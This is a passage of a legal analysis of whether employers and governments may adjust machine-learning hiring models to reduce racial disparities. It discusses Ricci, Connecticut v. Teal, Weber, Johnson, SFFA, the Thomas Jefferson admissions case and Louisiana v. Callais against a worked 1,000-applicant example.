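Kennedy added that if the city used the results and then faced a disparate impact suit, it could defend itself by arguing that discarding them would have risked disparate treatment liability. Despite that assurance, the Second Circuit let a Black firefighter bring a disparate impact challenge to the 60/40 weighting in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011).

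Suppose groups A and B in the 1,000-applicant example differ in race. The employer scores everyone, sees that the offers would split 150–50, and retrains the model with a penalty until the split is 120–80. The thirty people in A who lose their places are in much the same position as the New Haven firefighters. The original selection ratio of 0.5 doesn't give the employer a strong basis in evidence, and its other figures weaken its case. Under the unadjusted model, 80% of the offers in each group went to people who would do the job well, compared with 32% of the whole pool, so the scores look job-related. Under the adjusted model, 154 of the 200 offers go to such people instead of 160, and those who lost their places would argue that it isn't equally valid.

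*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about fairness constraints in general. Bent thought that an employer would probably lack a strong basis in evidence for adding one, because a model trained to find good employees is arguably job-related by design and a constraint usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The employer would have a stronger case with evidence of a particular flaw. It might find from independent records that managers had underrated workers in group B, or that gaps in employment history lowered people's scores without predicting their performance. Either finding would cast doubt on the model, and the second would also suggest an alternative that ignores those gaps.

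### Designing a fairer test before anyone takes it

Kennedy wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, "before administering a test or practice", how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The Court also did not object to efforts to ensure that all groups could apply and take part. It praised New Haven's care at the design stage, when the contractor deliberately surveyed extra minority firefighters.

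Bent applies this to the weights. If New Haven had discovered during the design stage that a different weighting was equally valid and likely to produce a smaller gap, it could lawfully have adopted that weighting for everyone. Kennedy thought the same change could well have been illegal once the results were in.

The timing matters partly because the candidates had spent months studying for an exam whose rules the city had announced, and partly because nobody can claim to have lost a promotion under an exam that never took place. Neither reason fits a hiring model very well. Applicants rarely know how a model will score them, so they can't prepare for it in the same way. A developer can also run each version on old records and see roughly what racial split it will produce, while New Haven's contractor could only guess at pass rates before exam day.

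Kennedy's passage on design was not necessary to decide the case, so it doesn't strictly bind other courts. It plainly covers removing questions unrelated to the job, but it is unclear whether it also covers choosing a design because it will produce 80 offers for group B. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that designing hiring practices to achieve a quota would still be intentional discrimination. The Court also left open whether a strong basis in evidence would be enough under the Constitution, which matters for public employers.

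### What later courts made of the timing

*Brennan* concerned school custodians in New York City. The federal government had accused the city's school board of using tests and recruiting methods that disadvantaged minorities and women. In a settlement, the board gave Black, Hispanic, Asian and female custodians permanent jobs and backdated seniority. Other custodians objected because they fell in the seniority ranking, which helped decide who could transfer to a better post and who would be laid off first.

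The board described the settlement as affirmative action, for which the Supreme Court had set looser conditions before *Ricci*. The Second Circuit disagreed that this description fit the backdated seniority. As Bent recounts, the court reasoned that an employer can have an affirmative action plan only if it sets up new procedures to promote equal opportunity in the future. An employer that discards the results of existing procedures because of their racial or gender makeup is giving benefits to particular individuals and has to meet the *Ricci* standard.

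Two years later, the same court decided *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). A white police captain had come first on the list from a 2006 promotion exam. Buffalo then introduced a new exam, which he didn't take, and filled the post he wanted from the new list. He argued that the city had dropped the old exam for racial reasons, as New Haven had. The Second Circuit assumed that Buffalo had partly wanted more racially balanced results, but still ruled for the city. It reasoned that Buffalo had changed its promotion system generally instead of rejecting a particular set of results for their racial makeup.

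*Maraschiello* is more encouraging for an employer that wants to replace a model, because it suggests that the candidate ranked first under an old test can't insist on keeping that test indefinitely. But Buffalo adopted a different exam and let everyone take it. The case doesn't establish that a city may write a new exam by searching for questions that produce a chosen racial split.

### When is "before" for a model that keeps changing?

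Unlike an exam given on a single day, a hiring model can be used over many rounds of hiring. If an employer hires every three months and retrains the model between rounds, it could respond to the racial split in January's results at several points.

| When the employer changes the model | Do the people it affects already have scores? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, after trials on past employees' records | No | Design stage in *Ricci* |
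| Between rounds, for new applicants only | No | *Maraschiello* |
| Between rounds, with earlier applicants on file scored again | Yes | *Ricci* |
| During a round, after scoring and before offers | Yes | *Ricci* |

Testing versions of a model on past records comes closest to what Kennedy allowed. The 1,000 past employees in the training data already have their jobs and lose nothing when the developer tries another version. Bent classifies a fairness constraint added at this stage as forward-looking under the distinction drawn in *Brennan*.

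Applicants whom the employer keeps on file are a harder case. New Haven's list was to last two years. Bent infers that the city probably couldn't have discarded it after filling only the first vacancies, although it was free to use another exam once the list had expired. An employer that promises to consider January's applicants for a year has made a similar commitment. It can use a new model to score April's applicants, but using that model to lower the rank of January's top applicants looks much more like *Ricci*.

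New Haven lost even though its candidates didn't know whether they had passed when the board first met, and the board didn't know whose scores it was discarding. An employer that intervenes during a round may therefore not be protected by the fact that nobody had received an offer or knew their score. It has a better argument if its applicants hadn't prepared, since Kennedy attributed part of the firefighters' injury to the time and money they had spent. But he classified the decision as race-based before he discussed their studying, so this argument may be more useful for showing that the harm was smaller than for showing that there was no violation.

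Some systems retrain every night. Suppose an employer instructs one to raise the weight on the penalty whenever the previous day's selection ratio falls below 0.8. The employer wrote that instruction before any of today's applicants applied. Each applicant gets one score from one model, so the people who lose under tonight's model never had a score under yesterday's, which helps the employer. But every adjustment responds to the racial makeup of actual results, so the system as a whole looks like a self-enforcing quota.

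Bent offers an analogy that would help the employer. An employer could try a neutral selection method, reject it if it failed the four-fifths rule, and move to the next-best neutral method. Training with a group constraint could be seen as the same search done faster by a computer. Bent concedes that this invites comparison with quotas. The analogy also fits an employer choosing among finished models better than one using a training penalty. Training toward a group target can lead a model to reward hair length, as it did in Lipton and colleagues' simulation, but a person looking for the next-best neutral method would have no reason to do that.

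### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

Timing may not matter if an employer uses separate cutoffs. Under section 703(l) of Title VII, an employer may not adjust scores, use separate cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results of" an employment-related test because of a protected trait.

Bent explains that Congress wrote the ban to end race-norming, which converts each raw test score into a percentile within the person's own racial group. In the 1980s the Department of Labor did this with a general aptitude test it used to refer people to employers, because average scores differed by race. A raw score of 300 could put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. The practice became a major issue in the debates over the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which banned it.

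In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court found that a Louisiana city had violated the ban by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex. A valid affirmative action plan would not have been a defense. Courts have allowed some leeway for physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court ruled that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women if the two standards were equally demanding.

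If the hiring model counts as a test, an employer that sets a cutoff score of 73 for racial group A and 64 for racial group B has violated section 703(l) of Title VII, which bars different cutoffs by race. A strong basis in evidence that a single cutoff would create disparate-impact liability probably wouldn't be a defense. In Ricci v. DeStefano, Justice Kennedy's majority opinion said that New Haven could not, as a matter of law, have adopted banding (treating scores within a range as equal) to make minority candidates' scores appear higher after it had seen the results.

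#### Is a learned model an "employment related test"?

Bent argues that a machine-learning selection model isn't an "employment related test" under Title VII. The statute doesn't define the phrase, but Congress used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same 1991 law. The Americans with Disabilities Act lists qualification standards, employment tests and other selection criteria separately, which suggests that a test is only one kind of selection tool. Congress also debated ability tests such as the Labor Department's, not machine learning of this sort.

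Bent gives the example of an employer that has a valid affirmative action plan and interviews white applicants with a grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. He thinks section 703(l) doesn't apply, because a grade average is a selection criterion and not an employment test. A model that predicts performance from grades, work history and similar facts would be outside the ban for the same reason.

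This argument is strongest for a model that reads résumés. It is much weaker for one that scores a video interview, a timed game or a set of test questions, because the applicant performs a task and receives a mark. Many hiring models score tasks like these, including the video-interview models that Rottman et al. studied. Even with résumés, a judge could reason that scoring applicants from 0 to 100 and setting a pass mark is, for the applicants, the same as giving them a test. Courts regularly apply general words to new technology, so Congress's failure to foresee machine learning doesn't settle the question.

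Even if an employer won this argument, Title VII's basic ban on treating people differently because of race would still apply to separate cutoffs, so the employer would need a justification for them. In Bent's example, the justification is the affirmative action plan.

A model that applies one formula and one cutoff to everyone seems to avoid section 703(l), though *Ricci* leaves some doubt. New Haven's alternative weights would also have applied to everyone, yet Kennedy thought that adopting them after the exam might have violated the section. A uniform change can therefore count as altering results because of race if the employer makes it after seeing the results and because of their racial pattern. An employer that trains with a penalty before scoring anyone can argue that it had no results to alter. Relabelling the training data does change results, but they are past employees' performance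 records, not applicants' test scores.

### Fair totals do not excuse an unfair step

An employer might leave a biased screening model in place and correct the totals later. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of correction as a defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required state employees seeking permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written test before it would consider them further. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from those who passed, which was 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates.

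Black candidates who had failed the test sued. Connecticut answered that Black candidates had done better overall, so the process had no disparate impact. The Court held, five to four, that the overall result was no defense. Title VII protects individuals, so the state couldn't make up for denying one Black employee a fair chance by promoting another. The state could still have tried to show that the test was job-related.

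Suppose the employer in the example uses its model only to choose 400 people for interviews. The model picks 300 of the 600 people in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B, so B's selection rate is half of A's. Interviewers then make 120 offers to A and 80 to B, which makes the final selection rates equal. Under *Teal*, the 300 people in B whom the model screened out can still challenge it, and the employer must show that the model is job-related. If the interviewers favored B to equalize the final rates, rejected applicants in A also have a disparate treatment claim.

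*Teal* is harder to apply inside a single model. A rule that rejects anyone without a degree is a separate step, much like Connecticut's test. But if a degree only adds a few points to a score with hundreds of other inputs, it may not count as a separate step, since Title VII lets a plaintiff treat inseparable elements as one practice. *Teal* may also be little help to people in group B who lose offers when a training penalty reorders their group. The finished model no longer selects B at a lower rate, so they can't easily show a disparate impact at any step. They would have to argue that the model lowered their scores because they were unlike typical members of their own race, which is closer to a disparate treatment claim.

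### The older room for affirmative action

Before *Ricci*, the Supreme Court had twice allowed employers to consider race or sex under a voluntary affirmative action plan. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) involved an aluminum plant in Louisiana where fewer than 2% of skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union agreed to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers until the two percentages were about equal. A white worker who did not get a place sued, and the Court upheld the plan.

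In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court upheld a California county agency's decision to promote a woman to road dispatcher over a man who had scored 75 to her 73 in interviews. None of its 238 skilled craft workers had been women. The agency's plan set a short-term goal of filling three of 55 expected openings in skilled crafts with women, and it treated sex as one factor among several.

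Together the two cases set three conditions for a plan:

1. It must respond to a clear imbalance in a job that employers have traditionally segregated.
2. It must not needlessly harm other workers or completely block their advancement.
3. If it reserves a specific number of places, it must be temporary, and the employer may use it to reach a balance but not to maintain one.

*Ricci* didn't overrule either case. In *Shea v. Kerry* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied both cases to a State Department hiring plan because the department had tried to open up jobs and hadn't changed the outcome of an existing process.

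An employer that trains its model toward the 120–80 split might satisfy the second condition, because group A still receives most of the offers and nobody loses a current job. The third condition would require the employer to remove the target once its workforce was balanced, and the system that adjusts itself every night would never do that. Bent considers the first condition the hardest to meet. It concerns the existing workforce, so an employer whose staff is already balanced can't meet it by showing that a new model would favor group A. For skilled jobs, *Johnson* also calls for comparing the workforce with qualified people. Group B supplies a quarter of the applicants who would do the job well, so a target that gives it 40% of the offers would be difficult to defend as a correction of past exclusion.

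Bent proposed relaxing the first condition so that an employer could also act on evidence that an unadjusted model would probably produce a serious disparity. The proposal drew support from 1979 EEOC guidelines, which allowed affirmative action in response to the likely effects of practices an employer was still considering. It lost that support when the commission voted on June 29 to rescind the guidelines as contrary to Title VII and Supreme Court precedent (EEOC, 2026). According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Justice Department had concluded earlier that month that the guidelines violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

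The rescission does not change Title VII (DirectEmployers, 2026). The commission declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* were still good law and left that question to the Justice Department. Former federal employment officials replied that the Supreme Court had not overturned either decision, FindLaw reported. But employers had relied on the guidelines to structure and defend their plans, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), and the former officials said the change would only expose employers that adopt new plans to more legal risk.

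### Claims by members of the majority

The Supreme Court has also made it easier for members of a majority group to sue. Several federal courts used to require them to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said she had lost a promotion to a lesbian and then her job to a gay man. The Court unanimously abolished the extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms.

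*Ames* concerned what a plaintiff must prove and did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, but its reasoning is in tension with decisions that let employers favor groups they had historically excluded. Its more immediate effect is that an applicant in group A who lost an offer when the employer adjusted its model can now bring her claim on the same terms as an applicant in group B.

In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), a New Jersey town had passed over Christopher Massey, a white deputy police chief, and made an Arab-Muslim captain its chief. The council members who voted for the captain conceded that they had considered his race and religion, and one testified that he preferred the captain partly because "he's a minority". The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, sent the case to trial under New Jersey's discrimination law and the Constitution. It predicted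 that New Jersey's highest court would follow *Ames*, and National Law Review called this the first federal appeals decision to apply *Ames* to state law.

Bergenfield defended its choice partly on grounds of diversity. The Third Circuit said that a bare preference for diversity is not a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for an employment decision, but accepted that a valid affirmative action plan could be. Such a plan must identify a racial imbalance and the basis for that finding, set a goal for correcting the imbalance, and set standards for reaching that goal. Bergenfield's equal opportunity policy lacked these elements, and the town had no evidence that the policy guided the council's vote.

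*Massey* wasn't a Title VII case, and a jury might still accept Bergenfield's other reasons. But an employer that adds a group penalty to its training code creates a written record that it took race into account. If its only explanation is that it wanted a more diverse group of hires, its justification is little stronger than Bergenfield's. To rely on *Weber* and *Johnson*, it would need a plan, written before it added the penalty, that explains which imbalance the penalty is meant to correct, why it chose that value of λ and when it will remove the penalty.

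## What does the Constitution say about neutral methods chosen for their racial effect?

A city that hires with a model has to obey the Constitution as well as Title VII. Suppose groups A and B differ in race and the city wants the 120–80 split. The Supreme Court almost never lets a government openly use race in deciding who gets an offer. But it has never squarely decided, for hiring or school admissions, whether a government may choose a rule for its expected effect on the racial mix if the rule itself never mentions race.

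Setting a separate cutoff for each racial group uses race explicitly. A model looks more like a neutral rule if the developer trains it with a penalty for differences in outcomes between racial groups but runs it without race as an input, unless a court decides that the training itself used race explicitly.

### Open use of race

When a government openly uses race, courts apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

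The closest precedent to a numerical weight in a model is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan scored undergraduate applicants on a 150-point scale, on which 100 points usually secured admission. Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants automatically received 20 points, while applicants with extraordinary artistic talent received at most five. The Court struck the system down, six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the automatic bonus made race decisive for virtually every minimally qualified applicant from those groups. He rejected the university's argument that it had too many applications to weigh each one individually. On the same day, the Court upheld the law school's admissions process, which considered race as one factor among many and assigned no fixed points.

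Separate cutoffs are mathematically equivalent to Michigan's bonus in *Gratz*. Passing people in group A at 73 and people in group B at 64 has the same effect as adding nine points to every score in B and passing everyone at 73. A training penalty is less direct, because people in A who resemble people in B get part of the bonus. A court could find this less objectionable than the bonus in *Gratz*, because no one gets points for their recorded race. But the city would then have to defend rewarding applicants for having traits that are statistically typical of a race.

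*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or *SFFA*, ended most of what the law school decision had allowed. Staff at Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race alongside everything else in an application and did not award fixed points for it. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, still found both programs unlawful. He reasoned that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. Places were limited, so a preference for some applicants counted against others because of their race. The universities also relied on racial stereotypes, and neither program had a logical end point.

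An outcome target would answer the first objection, because anyone can check whether a ratio has reached 0.8. It would be harder to defend under another part of the opinion. Harvard's staff watched the racial breakdown of each class as it took shape, and Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of admitted students in each of ten successive classes. Roberts took this as evidence of a focus on numbers, and repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional.

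*SFFA* did not ban neutral methods. Roberts let universities give credit for personal qualities, such as courage, that an applicant showed in an essay about race. But he warned them not to use essays to restore the old system, because "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) quoted that warning in a Supreme Court brief against a school board that had changed its admissions rules for racial reasons. The brief stretches the warning, which was about ways to reward individual applicants for their race. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that governments could still address the effects of past discrimination in ways that don't classify people by race.

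### Neutral rules with a racial aim

Anyone challenging a neutral rule under the Equal Protection Clause must prove that the government had a discriminatory purpose. The standard definition of purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney once earned the second-highest score for a post but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so lawmakers knew the rule would mostly hurt women. The Court upheld the preference, seven to two, because discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them.

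A city that keeps the unadjusted model, knowing that it will produce a 150–50 split, is in much the same position as Massachusetts, because it accepts the effect on group B without seeking it. A city that adds a penalty does seek an effect, because the penalty's only function is to close the gap. The city will say that it wanted more offers for B and merely accepted fewer for A. But with only 200 offers to give, the 30 that B gains are the 30 that A loses, and *Feeney* doesn't settle whether a court may treat the gain as intended and the loss as merely accepted.

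Justice Anthony Kennedy gave governments their best argument for distinguishing the pursuit of a racial goal from the classification of individuals by race in *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007). Seattle had used race as a tiebreaker when too many students chose the same high school. The Court rejected Seattle's plan and a similar one from Louisville, Kentucky, by five votes to four. Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but wrote separately that schools could still pursue diversity by choosing sites for new schools, drawing attendance zones with neighborhood demographics in mind, funding special programs, targeting recruitment and tracking results by race. He thought such measures were unlikely to need strict scrutiny, because they don't define any individual student by race.

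Choosing a school site to get a mixed intake is somewhat like choosing which factors a hiring model may use, and Kennedy plainly allowed a city to track selection rates. But the zoning he described involved only a general recognition of demographics, while a training penalty uses the recorded race of every person in the data to push the result toward a numerical target. Kennedy retired in 2018, and no majority of the present Court has adopted his list.

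### The Thomas Jefferson admissions case

The fullest test of Kennedy's approach so far involved Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in northern Virginia. The Fourth Circuit described the school's old admissions process in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). Eligible students paid a $100 fee and took three standardized tests, and the best scorers then took another exam and submitted two teacher recommendations. In 2019, 71.5% of TJ's students were Asian American. The following year, ten or fewer Black applicants received offers, and board members called for action on the shortage of Black and Hispanic students.

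In December 2020 the school board dropped the standardized tests. It divided about 450 of the 550 places among the region's public middle schools and opened the other 100 to all applicants. Staff judged applicants for those 100 places on grades, written answers and "experience factors", such as eligibility for free meals or attendance at a middle school that had sent few students to TJ. The board's resolution called for race-neutral methods that did not seek any particular racial mix. Asian American students' share of offers, usually 65 to 75%, fell to 54.36%.

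A group of parents sued, and the trial judge found that the board had acted partly to change the school's racial makeup to the detriment of Asian Americans. The judge ordered the board to stop using the policy. The Fourth Circuit reversed, two to one. Asian American students had made up 48.59% of applicants, according to the law firm LCW, so they still received more than a proportional share of offers. The majority concluded that the policy had no disparate impact on them and that the parents had not shown discriminatory intent. It therefore asked only whether the policy was a rational means to a legitimate end, and upheld it.

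Judge Toby Heytens joined the majority and wrote separately about the "troubling consequences" of the parents' claim. According to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*, he thought the parents were asking the court to strike down a neutral policy either because Asian American applicants had been somewhat more likely to get in under the neutral policy it replaced, or because the board had hoped to admit more Black and Hispanic students.

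The Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in February 2024. Justice Alito (2024) dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He compared applicants' chances before and after the change. Asian American students received 56 fewer offers even though the class had grown by 64 places, so in his view the policy bore more heavily on them, whatever share of offers they still received.

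Alito also imagined a school district where 15% of students are Black and ten of the 12 players on a high school basketball team are Black. The principal says there are too many Black players, and the coach removes five of them, using as cover a neutral rule that reserves places for each middle school. Black players would still make up about 42% of the team, so on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning they would have no claim. The example shows a weakness in the Fourth Circuit's arithmetic. It is less helpful on intent, which the two sides in the TJ case disputed, because it includes an admitted wish to remove Black players.

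The choice of comparison matters a great deal for the city's model. Group A supplies 60% of the applicants.

| Offers (A, B) | A's share of offers | A's selection rate | Does A get less than its share of applicants? | Is A worse off than under the old model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 50 | 75% | 25% | No | No change |
| 130, 70 | 65% | 21.7% | No | Yes |
| 120, 80 | 60% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 110, 90 | 55% | 18.3% | Yes | Yes |

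Under the Fourth Circuit's comparison, the city can close the whole gap without burdening group A, but under Alito's, moving even one offer burdens A, although a challenger would still have to prove intent. Alito's comparison also requires an earlier policy. If the city trained its first model with the penalty and never used another, A would have no earlier selection rate to compare with. It is odd for a constitutional claim to depend on which version the developer deployed first.

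A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Fourth Circuit's ruling is binding only in the five states it covers: Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. As Alito noted, the First Circuit has cited it favorably in a similar case about Boston's selective schools. Even in those five states, a city using a fairness constraint would have a weaker case than TJ's board, because the board disclaimed any racial target and the city would have written one into its training code.

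### The Voting Rights Act after *Callais*

*Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 2026, concerned a state that had openly pursued a racial goal because it thought a statute required it. That statute, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, forbids racial discrimination in voting rules. In 1980 four justices read it to cover only intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by adding a results test, which forbids practices that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they want. It also specified that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population. Congress had thus made Section 2 a disparate impact rule while explicitly warning against outcome targets.

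About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and its 2022 map had one Black-majority district out of six. A federal judge ruled that the map probably violated section 2. The state then drew a second Black-majority district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

The Supreme Court agreed with those voters, six to three. Justice Alito wrote that Louisiana had deliberately pushed the Black share of the district's voting-age population above 50%, so strict scrutiny applied. The Court had previously recognized only two compelling interests for using race: preventing imminent danger in prisons, and remedying specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination. Alito accepted that complying with section 2 could be a third, but only if the section was read much more narrowly. Under that reading, section 2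 had not required a second Black-majority district, so Louisiana had no justification for drawing one.

A state now violates section 2 only if the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Plaintiffs usually rely on an alternative map to show that the state could have drawn another minority-majority district. *Callais* sets two conditions for such a map:

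1. The plaintiffs can't use race as a criterion in drawing it.
2. It must meet all of the state's legitimate goals as well as the state's own map does, including political goals such as protecting particular incumbents.

Plaintiffs must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain. Past discrimination and its lasting effects count for much less than evidence of intentional discrimination today.

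Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, imagined a circular district that is 90% Black in the middle of a state whose other districts are 90% white. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and joins each slice to a mostly white district. Until *Callais*, this was a classic violation of section 2. Now the state can say it wanted six safe Republican seats. Black voters in her example mostly support Democrats, so no map with a Black-majority district can produce six Republican seats, and the plaintiffs lose at the first step.

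Kagan concluded that the majority had turned the results test back into the intent test that Congress rejected in 1982. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* makes the same criticism. The majority replied that plaintiffs need a strong inference of intentional discrimination, not a finding of it. That difference may not help plaintiffs much in a state that can cite a partisan goal.

Five weeks later, the Court applied the new test to Alabama in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026). Its unsigned order of June 2 let the state use its 2023 congressional map while the litigation continues, though a lower court had found that map intentionally discriminatory. In the Court's 2023 decision of the same name, the state had lost over an earlier map.

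The order's first sentence refers to "our colorblind Constitution". Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, write that a majority of the Court had never before used such a phrase approvingly. The Court used it to explain why it had revised its section 2 test, and the phrase decides nothing about neutral rules. Another part of the order could help a government accused of adopting a neutral rule for racial reasons, because the Court faulted the lower court for inferring a racial purpose without giving enough weight to the presumption that legislatures act in good faith. That presumption would give little help to a city whose training code penalizes racial gaps.

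### From district maps to trained models

Banks and colleagues argue that the reasoning in *Callais* could extend to AI. In their example, an employer finds that its screening model selects white applicants at a substantially higher rate than Black applicants. The employer either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate one with a smaller gap. They think courts could treat either response as racially discriminatory under *Ricci*. They add that, by the logic of *Callais*, only an effort to counter intentional discrimination would justify considering race.

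They distinguish between an AI system that produces unequal results, one that produces them through proxies for race, and a person who notices the disparity and tries to reduce it. Only the last involves a human decision-maker considering race. If they are right, an employer that ignores a gap in its model's results takes less constitutional risk than one that tries to close it.

Banks and colleagues oppose that outcome and present their argument as a description of where the law may be heading. They acknowledge that *Callais* doesn't by its terms change Title VII, that other scholars think race-aware adjustments need not trigger strict scrutiny, and that courts could limit *Ricci* to its facts. The Justice Department has already used *Callais* against disparate impact rules in employment, though its opinion doesn't bind courts.

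District maps resemble trained models in several ways. A map doesn't mention race, and everyone at the same address votes in the same district, much as everyone with the same features gets the same score from a model. Mapmakers can use racial data while drawing the lines, as a developer can during training. Louisiana also drew its map to meet a numerical target. The Supreme Court described map-drawing as an algorithm whose criteria the legislature chooses and ranks, and it left states free to use any criterion the Constitution doesn't forbid. A training penalty on the gap between groups A and B looks like a forbidden criterion.

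The rule for models could be stricter than the rule for electoral maps. In districting cases, strict scrutiny applies only if race was the government's predominant consideration. The Supreme Court described this as a departure from its usual approach, under which any role for race is generally enough to trigger it.

But *Callais* doesn't settle when a neutral rule with a racial aim counts as a use of race. The Court didn't have to decide that, because Louisiana acknowledged its racial goal and drew a district that gathered Black voters from distant cities. Banks and colleagues themselves observe that the Court defines racial classification very formally, and they think a model that reconstructs race from other features probably wouldn't meet that definition. If so, a city could argue that its adjusted model doesn't classify anyone by race either, although a challenger could still try to prove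 a discriminatory purpose.

The two statutes also rest on different constitutional powers. The Supreme Court narrowed section 2 partly because Congress had passed it to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination in voting. Congress applied Title VII to private employers under its power to regulate interstate commerce, which has no such limit. That part of *Callais* therefore doesn't threaten Title VII's effects test for private employers, but it might matter for state agencies, which Congress brought under Title VII in 1972 under its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment.

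The conditions for alternative maps are hard to translate into machine learning. Plaintiffs can't use race to draw a map, but someone has to look at its racial results afterward, since the map is only useful if it produces another minority-majority district. The Supreme Court expected experts to generate thousands or even millions of maps and find one with "greater racial balance" that meets all the state's goals. A developer could similarly train many models with no group penalty, keep the most accurate ones and compare their selection rates. Kagan complained that the majority never explained what it meant by using race, so it is unclear whether this comparison would count as using race. The developer would also put the chosen model into use, whereas a plaintiff only offers a map as evidence. The 120–80 model would fail the second condition anyway if the city's goal is to hire good workers,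 because it picks slightly fewer of them than the old model.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the city would need much better evidence than a low selection ratio. Under *Callais*, a government that wants to remedy past discrimination must identify specific instances of it and determine the precise scope of the injury. It can't rely on general discrimination in an industry or in society. Suppose the city proved that biased ratings by its own managers had deprived group B of ten offers in each round of hiring. A penalty that moved 30 offers would go well beyond that injury.

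Legal pressure to close a gap may not be a sufficient justification either. Before *Callais*, a federal judge had told Louisiana that its old map was probably illegal. The Supreme Court called the state's decision to replace it understandable but held the new map unconstitutional, because the judge had misread the statute. After *Callais*, a city that relied on *Ricci*'s "strong basis in evidence" standard as a constitutional defense would be taking a serious risk.

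A target for men and women would face a less demanding test than one for racial groups. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications, so the government must have an important aim and use means substantially related to it. *SFFA* and *Callais* were about race, so neither settles how much a government may do to balance offers by sex.

### Which private firms these cases reach

The Equal Protection Clause restrains only governments, but some of these decisions also apply to private organizations through statutes. Harvard, for example, is private but subject to Title VI because it accepts federal money. As Banks and colleagues explain, the Court assumed in *SFFA* that conduct violating the Equal Protection Clause also violates Title VI, and declined to reconsider the point because no party had asked it to. A private hospital or university that receives federal funds and uses a model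 to choose patients or students therefore has good reason to follow *Gratz* and *SFFA*.

Section 1981, which forbids race discrimination in contracts, applies more widely because it doesn't depend on federal money. In *Gratz*, the Court said that purposeful discrimination that violates the Equal Protection Clause also violates section 1981. A rejected applicant could cite this against a private employer or lender that set different cutoffs by race. An employer would answer that the Court has upheld voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII.

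Title VII has its own precedents, and *SFFA* didn't overrule them. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that Titles VI and VII use very similar language, which gives challengers an argument for reading them alike. *Feeney*, Kennedy's opinion in *Parents Involved* and the TJ ruling concern public bodies, although courts can borrow the reasoning about purpose in these opinions when they apply a statute. *Callais* and the 2026 *Milligan* order apply less directly because they concern how states draw electoral districts. If a vendor sold the same race-adjusted hiring model to a city and to a retailer that receives no federal money, the city might need a compelling interest to use it, while the retailer might be able to rely on a valid plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*.

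## Is a group-adjusted model a form of affirmative action?

If adjusting a model to close a racial gap counts as affirmative action, a private employer needs a valid plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*, and a city also needs a reason that survives strict scrutiny. Neither requirement applies if the model doesn't treat anyone differently because of race. The legal scholars who have written most about this want developers to be able to reduce racial gaps, but they disagree about whether doing so counts as affirmative action.

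### Why it looks like affirmative action

An instruction to a computer only to pick good employees does not mention race, so Bent argues that a developer who adds a fairness constraint has deliberately brought race into the hiring process. Bent expects courts to treat that as intent, because the Supreme Court in *Ricci* looked at what New Haven did and gave no weight to its benevolent aim.

Bent also describes how a rejected applicant could prove that the constraint kept her from getting a job. She could obtain the code through a lawsuit, switch off the constraint and run the program again on the same people. In the 1,000-applicant example, the offers would go from 120–80 back to 150–50, and at least 30 people in group A would gain offers they had been denied. Each could say that she would have been hired but for the employer's use of race. The employer couldn't defend itself by saying that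 its model also used hundreds of other facts, because Title VII doesn't require race to be the only cause.

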